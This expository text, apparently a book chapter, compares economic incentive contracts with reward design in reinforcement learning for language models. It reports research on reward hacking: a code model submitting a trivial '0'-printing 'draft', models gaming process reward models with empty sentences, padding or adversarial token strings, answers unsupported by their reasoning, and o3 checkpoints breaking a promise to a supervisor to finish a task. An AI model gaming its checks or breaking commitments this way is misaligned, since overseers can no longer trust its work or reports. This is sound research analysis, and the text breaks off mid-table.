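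Three other constraints on the grower's contract don't apply to a learning system: his right to refuse, his limited liability and the cost of his pay to the owner. The system can't refuse, its designer can set a reward of −1,000 as easily as −1, and 100 points cost her no more than 1. She can therefore choose rewards purely for the behavior they produce.

Even without these limits, Mirrlees's scheme of a severe penalty for a very rare result can still fail, because a learning system responds only to what happens during training. If a result comes up once in 10,000 attempts, a run of 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of never including it, in which case the size of the penalty makes no difference. A designer therefore needs more attempts when results are rare or noisy.

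### How the error shrinks with more attempts

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses a policy gradient. For each attempt i, the algorithm works out which adjustment to the policy would make that attempt more likely, written ∇log π. It multiplies the adjustment by the attempt's reward R and averages over N attempts:

ĝ = (1/N) Σ Rᵢ ∇log π(attemptᵢ)

On average, ĝ is the adjustment that raises the expected return fastest. Any one attempt is a poor guide to it, though. If v is the variance of a single attempt's contribution, the average of N independent attempts has variance v/N, so the typical error is

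√(v/N)

Halving the error takes four times as many attempts.

The grower's noise comes from the weather. When a language model solves a mathematics problem, the same written answer always earns the same reward, so all the randomness comes from the model's own choice of words, as Yang and colleagues point out. The model can't simply eliminate that randomness, because it finds better answers by trying different ones.

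Suppose a task has n steps, the system gets each one right with probability p, and the reward is 1 if all of them are right and 0 otherwise. The chance of success is s = pⁿ. Each step has its own setting in the policy, and raising the setting raises p. With the usual (logistic) kind of setting, a successful attempt contributes 1 − p to the estimate for that step, and a failed one contributes nothing. The mean contribution is s(1 − p) and the variance is s(1 − s)(1 − p)². Dividing the typical error by the mean gives

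relative error = √((1 − s)/(Ns))

When success is rare, this is roughly 1/√(Ns), where Ns is the expected number of successes in the batch. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) prove the same dependence in a more general model, where the signal-to-noise ratio grows in proportion to the number of attempts times the chance of success.

A principal pays a risk premium for as long as the contract lasts. In the linear model's worked example, the premium is 0.094 per period, or 0.94 over ten periods. By contrast, a developer pays only once for the extra training attempts that noise requires. After the policy has learned the task, she can run a million copies of it without repeating those attempts.

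Stronger incentives also affect contracts and training differently. Doubling the piece rate quadruples the risk premium, while doubling every reward doubles both the adjustment and its error, so the designer needs no extra attempts. A fixed sum is harmless in a contract but can add noise in training. If the task is a single step with p = 0.2, adding 10 points to the reward for every attempt leaves the average adjustment unchanged but multiplies its variance by about 180. Algorithms avoid this by subtracting a baseline, usually the average reward, before they compute the adjustment.

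### A task with five steps

If a task has five steps and the system gets each one right 20% of the time, it completes the task with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. If only the outcome is rewarded, the first success takes 3,125 attempts on average, and until then the system has nothing to learn from.

Suppose the designer rewards each step and the system learns the steps in order. It needs five attempts on average to get a step right for the first time. If one success is enough to learn a step, the whole task takes about 25 attempts.

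| Steps | Chance of getting all of them right | Attempts to first full success | Attempts if learned in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 25 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.032% | 3,125 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.00001% | about 9.8 million | 50 |

The figures in the last column are too low, because one success is seldom enough in practice. Still, they grow in proportion to the number of steps, while those in the column before it multiply by five with every step. In a simulated task in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026), a single success took more than 12 million attempts.

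The advantage of step rewards depends on the steps being hard. If the system already gets each of the five steps right 90% of the time, it completes the task on 59% of attempts, and step rewards can speed up learning only a little.

Multiplying the chances of success on separate steps may also understate the difficulty of completing them all. Motwani and colleagues tested a small model that solved 83% of grade-school math problems. They then paired problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. If errors were independent, the model would have solved 69% of the pairs. It solved 35%, apparently because using an earlier result in a later problem is a separate skill.

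### Which step deserves the credit

Suppose the system gets four steps right and the fifth wrong. An outcome reward gives the attempt 0, the same as if every step had been wrong. If another attempt succeeds despite a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely too. Working out how much each action contributed to the result is called credit assignment.

The table shows how many attempts it takes to estimate the adjustment for one step to within 10%, assuming that the five steps are separate problems and the algorithm subtracts the average reward.

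| Reward the algorithm uses for a step | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 if all five steps are right | about 312,000 |
| Number of right steps in the attempt | 625 |
| 1 if that step is right | 225 |

In the second row, luck on the other four steps makes the reward noisier, much as weather did in the grower's pay, and this extra noise grows with the number of steps. Fu and colleagues prove more generally that, as tasks get longer, the signal-to-noise ratio shrinks exponentially under an outcome reward and in proportion to 1/√n when every step shares the total. When each step gets its own credit, the ratio falls much more slowly at worst, and on some tasks it rises.

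GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method, samples a group of attempts at the same problem, often 16. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's spread. In the standard form, every word in an attempt gets the same score. If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. In the five-step task, only about one group in 200 would include a success.

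A designer can also start with shorter tasks instead of rewarding each step. Motwani and colleagues trained their model on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, rewarding only the final answer. In their analysis, the batch size needed to train directly on the full length grows exponentially with the number of steps, but it grows only linearly with either this curriculum or step rewards.

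The experiment supported the curriculum, though accuracy stayed low. The curriculum raised the model's accuracy on five-problem chains from 3.6% to 9.8%. With the same computing budget, accuracy on those chains was 1.5% after training only on five-problem chains and 3.9% after training only on single problems.

### When step rewards speed learning

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano, 2022) gave an early proof that the right shaped rewards reduce the number of attempts a system needs. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) seems to point the other way, because it shows that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, apart from a factor that grows polynomially with the length of the task. That factor is far smaller than the exponential one in the five-step example.

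The two results are consistent because Jia, Rakhlin and Xie assume good data coverage, meaning roughly that the data already include the kinds of behavior the system needs to learn. If the data contain successful attempts, the system can find the choices they share. In the five-step example, the system uses most of its attempts to find the first success.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates the remaining gap for training a system to check chains of reasoning. By its estimate, step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about n/ln n for a chain of n steps, or about 6.7 for 20 steps. The 6.7 is rough, because a bound like this shows how the gap grows but leaves its size uncertain.

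Experiments on long tasks fit this account fairly well. Fu and colleagues used synthetic math problems that need a chain of n operations. They took the intermediate results from a reference solution and had a second model judge which of them an attempt had reached. Each part of an attempt earned credit for the new results it reached. They compared this reward with an outcome reward and with a judge that scored each part for logical consistency.

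| Success rate after training | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13% | 6% | 6% |
| Outcome reward | 68% | 8% | 9% |
| Credit for intermediate results, shared by the whole attempt | 76% | 33% | 9% |
| Credit for intermediate results, part by part | 65% | 42% | 19% |
| Score for logical consistency | 33% | 8% | 8% |

On the shortest problems, the outcome reward did as well as part-by-part credit. On longer ones, the model learned almost nothing from the outcome reward, while credit for progress helped. Rewarding logical consistency did worse than the outcome reward at every length, presumably because consistent reasoning can still lead away from the answer. On ordinary competition problems, partial credit had small, mixed effects. The model trained with it scored 37.9% on one contest and 53.5% on another, compared with 35.4% and 56.0% for outcome training.

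Unlike potential-based shaping, this method lets a failed attempt keep its partial credit. An attempt that reaches the answer gets full credit, including for any intermediate results it skipped. Fu and colleagues prove that the best policies are the same as under an outcome reward, provided some policy can reach the answer almost every time.

That condition matters because partial credit and an outcome reward can favor different approaches. Suppose one approach solves a problem half the time and otherwise makes no progress, while another always reaches 60% of the intermediate results but never the answer. Partial credit favors the second approach, 0.6 to 0.5, while an outcome reward favors the first.

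A natural form of partial credit for a program is the share of test cases it passes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared this with an all-or-nothing reward on three models. In their main setup, partial credit sped up early learning, but the model ended up solving about 41% of test problems on the first try with either reward. Given 16 tries, it solved 55.6% when trained with partial credit and 57.6% when trained with the all-or-nothing reward.

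The partial credit did vary. In groups whose rewards differed, 47% of the attempts scored between 0 and 1. But the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to correct. A crude program tailored to the easy cases may pass most tests, while a nearly correct one with a small bug may fail most of them. When no attempt passed every test, the adjustments tended to point in different directions and cancel out.

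A badly chosen partial reward can do harm. In *Agnostics* (2025), a model learning to write code earned 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for a program that ran without crashing but gave a wrong answer. It learned to call its answer a "draft" and submit a program that just printed something like "0". If an honest attempt is correct 5% of the time and crashes 30% of the time, it earns 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.18 on average, less than the certain 0.2 for printing "0".

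Step scorers make mistakes, and wrong answers often earn high step scores. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) limits this damage by subtracting, for each problem, the average step score of the wrong attempts from each wrong attempt's score. With this method, a small model scored 74.9% on a set of 500 math problems. Without the subtraction it scored 67.8%, about the same as with an outcome reward alone (68.4%).

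They attribute the improvement to noise reduction and say that the average adjustment doesn't change. That would be true if they subtracted the same amount from every attempt. A flat bonus given only to wrong attempts makes wrong attempts more likely, so removing it also changes what the system learns.

### Taking the step rewards away

Once step rewards have made full success common, the designer can drop them, along with any bad habits they encourage, because the outcome reward then carries enough information. In the five-step example, the algorithm needed about 312,000 attempts to estimate an adjustment to within 10% from outcomes alone. If step rewards first raise the chance of getting each step right from 20% to 90%, it needs about 770 attempts.

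Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, show how much this can matter. They invented a programming language for a factory puzzle, so that no model could have seen solutions during its earlier training. On one family of puzzles, their starting model failed all 128 tries at each puzzle. It learned nothing from an all-or-nothing reward. With credit for each test passed, it stopped improving after about 100 training steps and still produced almost no complete solutions.

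They then switched the model trained with partial credit to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, or about 350,000 attempts at their usual 768 per step, it still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. The partial credit had only made success possible, and the model still needed many more attempts to achieve it.

Li and colleagues tried the same switch a third of the way through training and saw no clear benefit. Their models could already solve many of the problems, so an all-or-nothing reward gave them something to learn from at the start. Passing more tests may also have been a better sign of progress on the factory puzzles. The evidence for a warm-up is strongest where the system starts with no successes.

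Employers do something similar when they pay a new salesperson a salary for her first few months and then move her to commission. The salary supports her while she can't sell much. A learning system needs no income, so its step rewards only help it learn.

A grower and a trained policy also differ in what happens when rewards for how they work stop. If a farm owner stops paying a grower for careful work, the grower has no reason to keep taking care, because it still takes effort. A policy keeps the steps it was rewarded for until further training changes it. If those steps contribute to the outcome, training on the outcome reinforces them. If they don't, training may replace them with something better, which is what the designer wants unless she cared about the steps themselves.

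### Putting risk aversion back

A designer who wants a system to avoid bad results can use risk-sensitive reinforcement learning. One method replaces the return R with −exp(−rR), the utility function of the risk-averse agent in the linear model. Another maximizes conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst results, such as the lowest 5%.

Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The first always earns 10 points. The second earns 12 points 95% of the time but ends in a crash worth −10 points the other 5%, for an average of 10.9. A standard system takes the second route. With the exponential function and r = 0.1, the second route is worth the same as a guaranteed 8.6 points, so the system takes the first. A system that maximizes the average of its worst 5% of trips also takes the first route, because the worst 5% of trips on the second are all crashes.

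The designer gives up 0.9 points per trip on average to avoid the crashes. Like a risk premium, this loss recurs every period, but it reflects her own dislike of risk and doesn't go to the robot. Focusing on the worst 5% of attempts also slows learning, because the system learns from only one attempt in 20.

Some common methods depart from the plain average as a side effect. GRPO takes the difference between each reward and the group's average, then divides it by the spread of rewards in the group. In a group of 16 attempts, a lone success therefore scores 3.9, while each of eight successes scores 1. This gives more weight to rare successes, and Li and colleagues note that it may bias the result.

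Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRAG-R1*, seek out variance when they train models to search for information. They give each attempt a priority equal to its reward times the variance of rewards on that question, plus the average reward, and train only on the attempts with the highest priority. They reason that a model can learn more from a question with mixed results.

Whether the formula works that way depends on the scale of the rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1, attempts at a question the model always answers correctly get a priority of 1. Successes on a question it answers correctly half the time get 0.75, so the easy question ranks higher. If success earns 3 points instead, the priorities are 3 and 8.25, and the harder question ranks higher.

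### When the training budget is limited

The system is not risk-averse, but noise still matters to a developer with a limited budget. If each attempt costs 2 cents, the first success costs about $60 on the five-step task and about $195,000 on the ten-step task. She may therefore prefer a slightly wrong step reward to a correct but noisy outcome reward.

The choice resembles Baker's comparison of distortion and risk. If a reward's average adjustment is off by a fraction b, and a single attempt has relative variance v, the expected squared error with N attempts is

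b² + v/N

For the five-step task, v is about 3,124 with the outcome reward, which has no bias, and 2.25 with a reward for each step. If the step reward is off by 20%, b² is 0.04, and the step reward gives the more accurate adjustment for batches smaller than about 78,000 attempts. For larger batches, the outcome reward is more accurate.

This comparison covers a single adjustment, but training makes hundreds. The noise partly cancels out across batches, while the bias pushes in the same direction every time. A less noisy but biased reward can therefore be the better choice for the first batches and the worse choice for the whole run.

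## Visible steps that are hard to judge

A step reward is biased when whoever judges the steps makes mistakes. In the economists' basic model, the farm owner can't see how hard the grower works, whereas the designer of a learning system has a complete record of the trajectory. When a language model solves a math problem, the designer can read every line of its working, but she may not know whether a line is right or whether it helped.

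### Work the buyer can watch but not judge

The farm owner would have the same problem if she watched the grower all day but knew nothing about tomatoes. Prendergast's principal and the owner of Ouchi's boutique have a similar problem because neither knows which conduct to pay for.

Economists have also studied the problem from the buyer's side. A shopper can judge a shirt before she buys it and a restaurant meal after she eats it. A credence good is one whose quality she can't judge even afterward, because she lacks the expertise or because finding out would cost more than it is worth. Car repairs and medical treatment are common examples.

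Suppose 70% of broken boilers need only a cleaning and 30% need a new pump, and a new pump would fix either kind. A technician charges $100 for a cleaning, which earns him $50, and $450 for a pump, which earns him $150. He has a reason to sell everyone a pump, and if he does, customers pay $245 more than necessary on average. A customer can watch him fit the pump and see the boiler running afterward and still not know whether she needed a new pump. One remedy is to set the prices at $130 and $380, so that he earns $80 either way and has no reason to lie.

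Checking a model's final answer is like checking that the boiler runs, since the answer can be right even if the reasoning was wrong. But the technician knows which repair the boiler needs, and earning the same profit on every repair removes his reason to hide it. A language model may be unable to detect that its reasoning is wrong. Training makes whatever the judge scores highly more common, whether or not the model can detect the errors, so the designer needs a better judge.

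### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school math problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Some versions of their model learned only from final answers. These versions attempted each problem many times, and the researchers trained them on the attempts that ended correctly. Other versions learned by imitating people's worked solutions, which take hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) each, compared with one to four for a final answer.

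The researchers then had people check the reasoning in solutions that reached the right answer. In the table, an "outcome-trained" reward model learned only from whether final answers were right.

| How the model learned | How it chose among 96 attempts | Reasoning errors among correct answers | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Worked solutions | Most common answer | 11.4% | 22.3% |
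| Final answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Scores from an outcome-trained reward model | The same reward model | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| Worked solutions, then scores from an outcome-trained reward model | The same reward model | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Worked solutions, then scores from a process reward model | The same reward model | 3.8% | 12.9% |

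A model trained only on final answers got nearly as many answers right as one trained on worked solutions and needed far less human labeling, but its reasoning was worse. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly answered 12, but its reasoning included the statement that there are "2 days in a day".

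The lowest rate of reasoning errors was 3.4%, compared with 14.0% for an earlier model, Google's PaLM. The model with the lowest rate first imitated worked solutions and then learned from a reward model trained on outcomes. After each step, that reward model predicted whether the attempt would end in the right answer. Its predictions agreed with people's verdicts on the steps 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step was easier for the reward model than working out the answer. They concluded that low reasoning error requires either feedback on steps or a reward model that imitates such feedback.

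Even at this level, raters disagreed about which steps were wrong. For the model in the first row, two raters agreed on an error in 7.9% of solutions, while at least one found an error in 31.7%. The gap between 3.4% and 3.8% is therefore too small to mean much.

Uesato and colleagues also warn that math may be a favorable case, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, bad conduct can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied. They suggest rewarding outcomes when there is a reliable and complete way to evaluate them, and rewarding steps otherwise. But rewarding steps requires more knowledge. Someone who doesn't know how to lay out a computer chip can still reward a layout for using little power and space, but couldn't judge each step of the design.

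*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports this caution. The paper reports that models trained to judge whether an attempt had succeeded, and rewarded only for that verdict, also became better at finding the first wrong step. On records of AI agents carrying out tasks, the average gain was 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, smaller than in math. An agent may fail because it left something out or searched in the wrong places, and then there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

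### Choosing the best of many solutions

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) strengthened the case for step feedback with a study at OpenAI that used harder problems, a more capable model and far more human feedback. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as right, wrong or neutral. The neutral label covered steps that were subtly misleading, or technically valid but unhelpful.

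Their process reward model estimated the probability that each step was right, and they multiplied these estimates to score the whole solution. A solution with ten steps at 0.98 each would score 0.82. If one of those steps fell to 0.3, the score would be 0.25.

The reward model chose the highest-scoring of up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and 78.2% of the chosen solutions had the right answer. On 234 questions from recent math, physics and chemistry exams, choosing from 100 solutions each, it got 72.9% right. On the same questions, a reward model trained on final answers got 63.8% right, and taking the most common answer got 61.3%.

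The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so comparing them didn't isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the reward models were trained on the same solutions and only the labels differed. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, but step labels also show where the first mistake is in a wrong one.

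They also estimated that carefully selecting which solutions to label made each step label about 2.6 times as useful. Most of the selected solutions were wrong ones that an earlier reward model had scored highly, because a judge has the most to learn from those cases.

In these experiments, the reward model only chose among finished solutions. The model that wrote them never learned from the scores, so it could not adapt to the reward model's mistakes. Reinforcement learning trains the writing model on the scores, so if the reward model overrates confident but wrong solutions, the writing model learns to produce more of them.

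### Training on step scores

The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on checkable final answers to train R1-Zero, an early version of its R1 reasoning model. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1's developers listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. It also cites the developers on the risk that a model will learn to exploit scores produced by a neural network.

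Scoring steps also takes a lot of labor or computation. Designers can pay people to label steps, or they can have the model finish the solution many times from each step and count how often the answer is right. A ten-step solution with eight completions from each step requires 80 extra completions. This count measures how promising a step is rather than whether it is sound, so rewarding it is closer to paying for results in installments than to paying for conduct.

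In math, where a program can check the answer, DeepSeek's choice fits the rule that Uesato and colleagues suggested. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) show what can go wrong with process reward models, the alternative, by testing open ones from two families, Skywork and Qwen, in three ways.

The first was to edit solutions and see how the scores changed. A good judge would ignore new wording and give a much lower score to a solution that no longer made sense. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

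| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Pair it with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Both models correctly ignored the new wording but often missed serious errors. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork caught mismatched questions more reliably than Qwen, but these averages suggest the opposite, so it is safer not to say which errors each model misses.

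The second test searched for strings of tokens that would raise the score of any flawed solution they were added to. On the smaller Skywork model, adding 100 tokens raised the average score on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The strings consisted mostly of formatting and connecting words such as "therefore". The average score from a larger Skywork model rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and Qwen's fell. Each figure comes from only eight solutions, and finding the strings requires access to the reward model's internal workings.

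The third test needed no such access. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on hard problems from an American high-school contest and rewarded it only with step scores. With Skywork as the judge, the model's average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but it never solved more than about 4% of the problems. With Qwen as the judge, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which got a perfect score because it contains no mistakes.

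They then reworded the solutions of the model that Skywork had trained. Its average score on new problems had risen from 0.246 to 0.641, but fell to 0.472 after the rewording. They attribute this drop of 0.169, which is 43% of the gain, to style. The other 57% doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, because the model still solved almost none of the problems.

The model could solve hardly any of the problems at the start, so rewarding final answers would probably have taught it little too. The experiment shows that step scores can rise without the answers improving, but not that rewarding steps would ruin a more capable model, or one that is also rewarded for being right.

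*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the scores mislead. Of the features that a Qwen process reward model uses to recognize reasoning, 80% responded to formatting, such as spacing and punctuation, rather than to mathematics. Process reward models helped ordinary math models choose their steps, but did not help models trained to reason at length and sometimes made them worse. The models trained to reason at length write differently from standard worked solutions, so the reward model is scoring an unfamiliar style.

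A judge can also miss a mistake because everything around it is sound. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues describe a solution that wrongly assumed four variables were equal, and so gave 3/4 as the maximum of an expression whose true maximum is about 0.81. The solution was otherwise orderly and scored 0.736, compared with an average of 0.643 for wrong attempts at the same problem.

### Adding up the steps or taking the worst

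The way a designer combines step scores matters as much as the scores themselves. In standard reinforcement learning, each step gets credit for its own reward plus all later rewards. Cheng and colleagues argue that this is the main reason training on step scores leads to reward hacking. In their example, a real nine-step solution, the first three steps discuss the problem and the other six try to solve it. The table shows the credit each step gets under three rules, with negative scores for wrong steps.

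| Step | Score | Sum of this and later scores | Strict minimum | Softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.14 |
| 2, thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.19 |
| 3, thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.23 |
| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.27 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.32 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
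| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.05 |

Under the sum, training makes the thinking steps more likely and the solving steps less likely, even though the answer is wrong. Over many rounds, the model learns to talk about problems without solving them.

Under the strict minimum, the whole solution is worth as much as its worst step, here step 7. That step and everything leading up to it get −0.70, and later steps get nothing. Training then discourages the whole approach, as it would after a wrong final answer. In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a softer version that replaces each score r with

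r* = r × exp(−r/T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and then adds up the new scores as usual. The sum in the denominator runs over all the steps. The weights are largest for the lowest scores, and as T shrinks toward zero, the rule becomes the strict minimum. The table uses T = 1, which puts the most blame on the first wrong step.

Scoring a solution by its lowest step score instead of the sum also removes the reward for padding. Suppose a reward model gives 0.95 to each step of a solution with five useful steps, and 0.9 to each step of one with 20 trivial steps. The trivial solution scores higher by the sum (18 to 4.75), but the useful one scores higher by the minimum (0.95 to 0.9).

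Averaging the scores doesn't solve the problem. In Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, a simple formula shows when padding pays. If a solution has k steps with average score a, and the model adds m steps with average score b, the average changes by

m(b − a)/(k + m)

Padding therefore raises the average score whenever the extra steps score higher on average than the rest. If five steps average 0.7 and the model adds five restatements that score 0.9, the average rises to 0.8. In tests on 4,687 solutions, adding redundant steps raised the Qwen model's score by more than 10% for 47.6% of them.

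But scoring a solution by its lowest step score rewards saying little. Each extra step is another chance to make a mistake, so the safest solution may have one step or none. Qwen's score in the third test of *Reward Under Attack* was a minimum, and the model trained on it ended up writing a single empty sentence. Cheng and colleagues also found models that wrote one step or none, and others that only talked about the problem. They changed the baseline calculation to discourage very short solutions, and in some runs added a few rewards for checked answers.

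Training on step scores alone collapsed almost immediately with the sum, but with the minimum it did about as well as training on checked answers and took only about 30% as many training steps. The best version of Cheng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter math model combined step scores with a 10% share of checked-answer rewards, and averaged 53.3% across five sets of problems. They started from stronger models than Tiwari and colleagues did, which may be part of why the minimum worked for them.

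### Right answers with worse reasoning

Rewarding only the final answer avoids the errors of a faulty step judge, but it gives every step in a solution the same credit. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured how often that credit is misplaced in 1,000 math solutions from a small model. It found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with the right answer, and 49.9% were right in solutions with the wrong answer.

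Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) found in *Prioritizing the Best* that training on final answers can make a model's reasoning less reliable while its answers improve. They trained a model on questions about images, then had another model check whether the written reasoning supported the stated answer. In one failure, the model's reasoning led to −11, but it gave 10 as its final answer, which was correct and so earned full reward. The table gives averages over five tests.

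| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers that the reasoning supports | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 47.3% | 1.7 points |
| Final answers only | 53.6% | 47.4% | 6.2 points |
| Final answers plus step scores | 49.1% | 46.8% | 2.3 points |
| Final answers plus a grade for each solution's reasoning | 53.8% | 52.3% | 1.5 points |
| Final answers plus a ranking of correct solutions | 55.9% | 54.7% | 1.2 points |

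Training on final answers raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but almost none of the gain came from answers that the reasoning supported. Adding step scores reduced this mismatch between reasoning and answers but eliminated nearly all the improvement in accuracy. Jia and colleagues report that step scores helped early in training and became less useful as the model's writing changed.

The method that did best compares correct solutions to the same problem. A judge ranks them, and each solution's score is the share of the others that it beats, with a tie counting as half. The designer subtracts the average score from each solution's score and adds the result to the 1 point for a correct answer. If four solutions are correct and the middle two tie, the rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Wrong answers earn nothing, so a fluent but wrong solution can't outscore a correct one. The judge only has to decide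 which correct solutions are better argued, which is easier than grading each one reliably. The check for consistency is still fairly weak, though, because flawed reasoning can support the right answer.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), a much smaller study, also found worse reasoning after training on final answers. Accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 33% to 54%, while the share of valid solutions in a sample of 45 questions fell from 56% to 40%. Rewarding steps that matched a reference solution raised accuracy further, to 64%. The abstract says this also improved the reasoning, but in the paper's results the share of valid solutions fell to 22%, as the model wrote long and sometimes contradictory solutions. The shares of valid solutions are very rough because they come from only 45 questions.

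Sometimes the model doesn't need its written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by cutting a model's reasoning short at different points and making it answer immediately. If the answer is just as likely without most of the reasoning, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. They also removed the answer from the reasoning and asked a second model to work it out, once with the question and once without. If the second model gave the same answer both times, they counted the reasoning as sufficient.

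Researchers trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded only the results. After training, the reasoning had less effect on the answer in 19 of them and was less sufficient for reaching it in 17. Where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well, so the written reasoning contributed little. On puzzles where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, both measures tended to improve. Training on results therefore doesn't always make reasoning worse, but it doesn't reward the model for keeping its reasoning useful when it can find the answer another way.

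The designer can read every word of a learning system's trajectory, but the words may not show the computation that produced the answer. That computation is the part of the system's work that resembles hidden effort.

Yu and colleagues improved the reasoning in two ways. One was to train the model on a few good worked examples before the reinforcement learning. The other was to add a reward for either measure, which improved both measures without reducing accuracy. However, rewarding how reasoning looks can make it less informative, because a model can learn to write what the judge likes regardless of how it reached the answer. Here, the most obvious way to do that was to copy the question into the reasoning, so that the second model could solve the puzzle itself. Yu and colleagues repeated the test after removing any restatement of the question, and the reasoning still scored better than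 before.

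## Pay motivates an agent; reward changes it

The tomato grower hears his terms before he starts work. If the owner offers a bonus for a good harvest, the grower weighs the money against the effort and decides how hard to work. In the standard theory, the contract doesn't change what he wants. A machine-learning model can be trained without being told the terms. The training algorithm calculates the reward after the attempt and uses it to change the model's policy.

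Suppose a system gets a step right 20% of the time, and a logistic setting like the one described earlier controls that step. The setting is then ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. The system gets the step right on one attempt and the reward is 1. If the algorithm applies the full adjustment, it adds 1 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.8, to the setting, and the chance of a right step rises to 36%. With a reward of 0, the chance would have stayed at 20%. The reward appears only in the algorithm's arithmetic, and the system doesn't need any information about it. This is why a policy keeps behaving as before when the reward changes, until further training alters it.

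### Whether a trained system pursues reward

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a system trained by reinforcement learning probably won't try to collect as much reward as possible, though people often describe it that way. He defines a reward optimizer as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

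He imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever the robot's policy was doing at the time, probably recognizing trash and moving its arm. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, but training has never strengthened a tendency to seek the button. A robot that aims to clear away trash would have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead.

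Turner rejects the objection that training should produce systems that want reward because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and most people care about other things. Training also selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, a system that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. Proofs that some algorithms end up with the reward-maximizing policy apply when the system explores enough to discover every source of reward, but a real system that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

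In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, such as the policy gradient. A program that searches ahead for the moves with the highest predicted score does pursue that score. Some critics think language models also pursue their reward, and cite reward hacking as evidence. But a model that copies the expected answers into its program may only have learned that copying works, so its behavior alone doesn't show whether it is pursuing the reward.

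Language models pose a harder problem for Turner because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. If a model reasons about what the grader will reward and then scores well, training strengthens that reasoning. Turner wrote in his original essay that he hadn't yet analyzed this case, and he has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more likely.

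Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models act on beliefs about their graders. They used versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved during reinforcement learning, without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, one on documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents stating the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

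| Version of o3 | Documents say grader rewards finishing | Documents say grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
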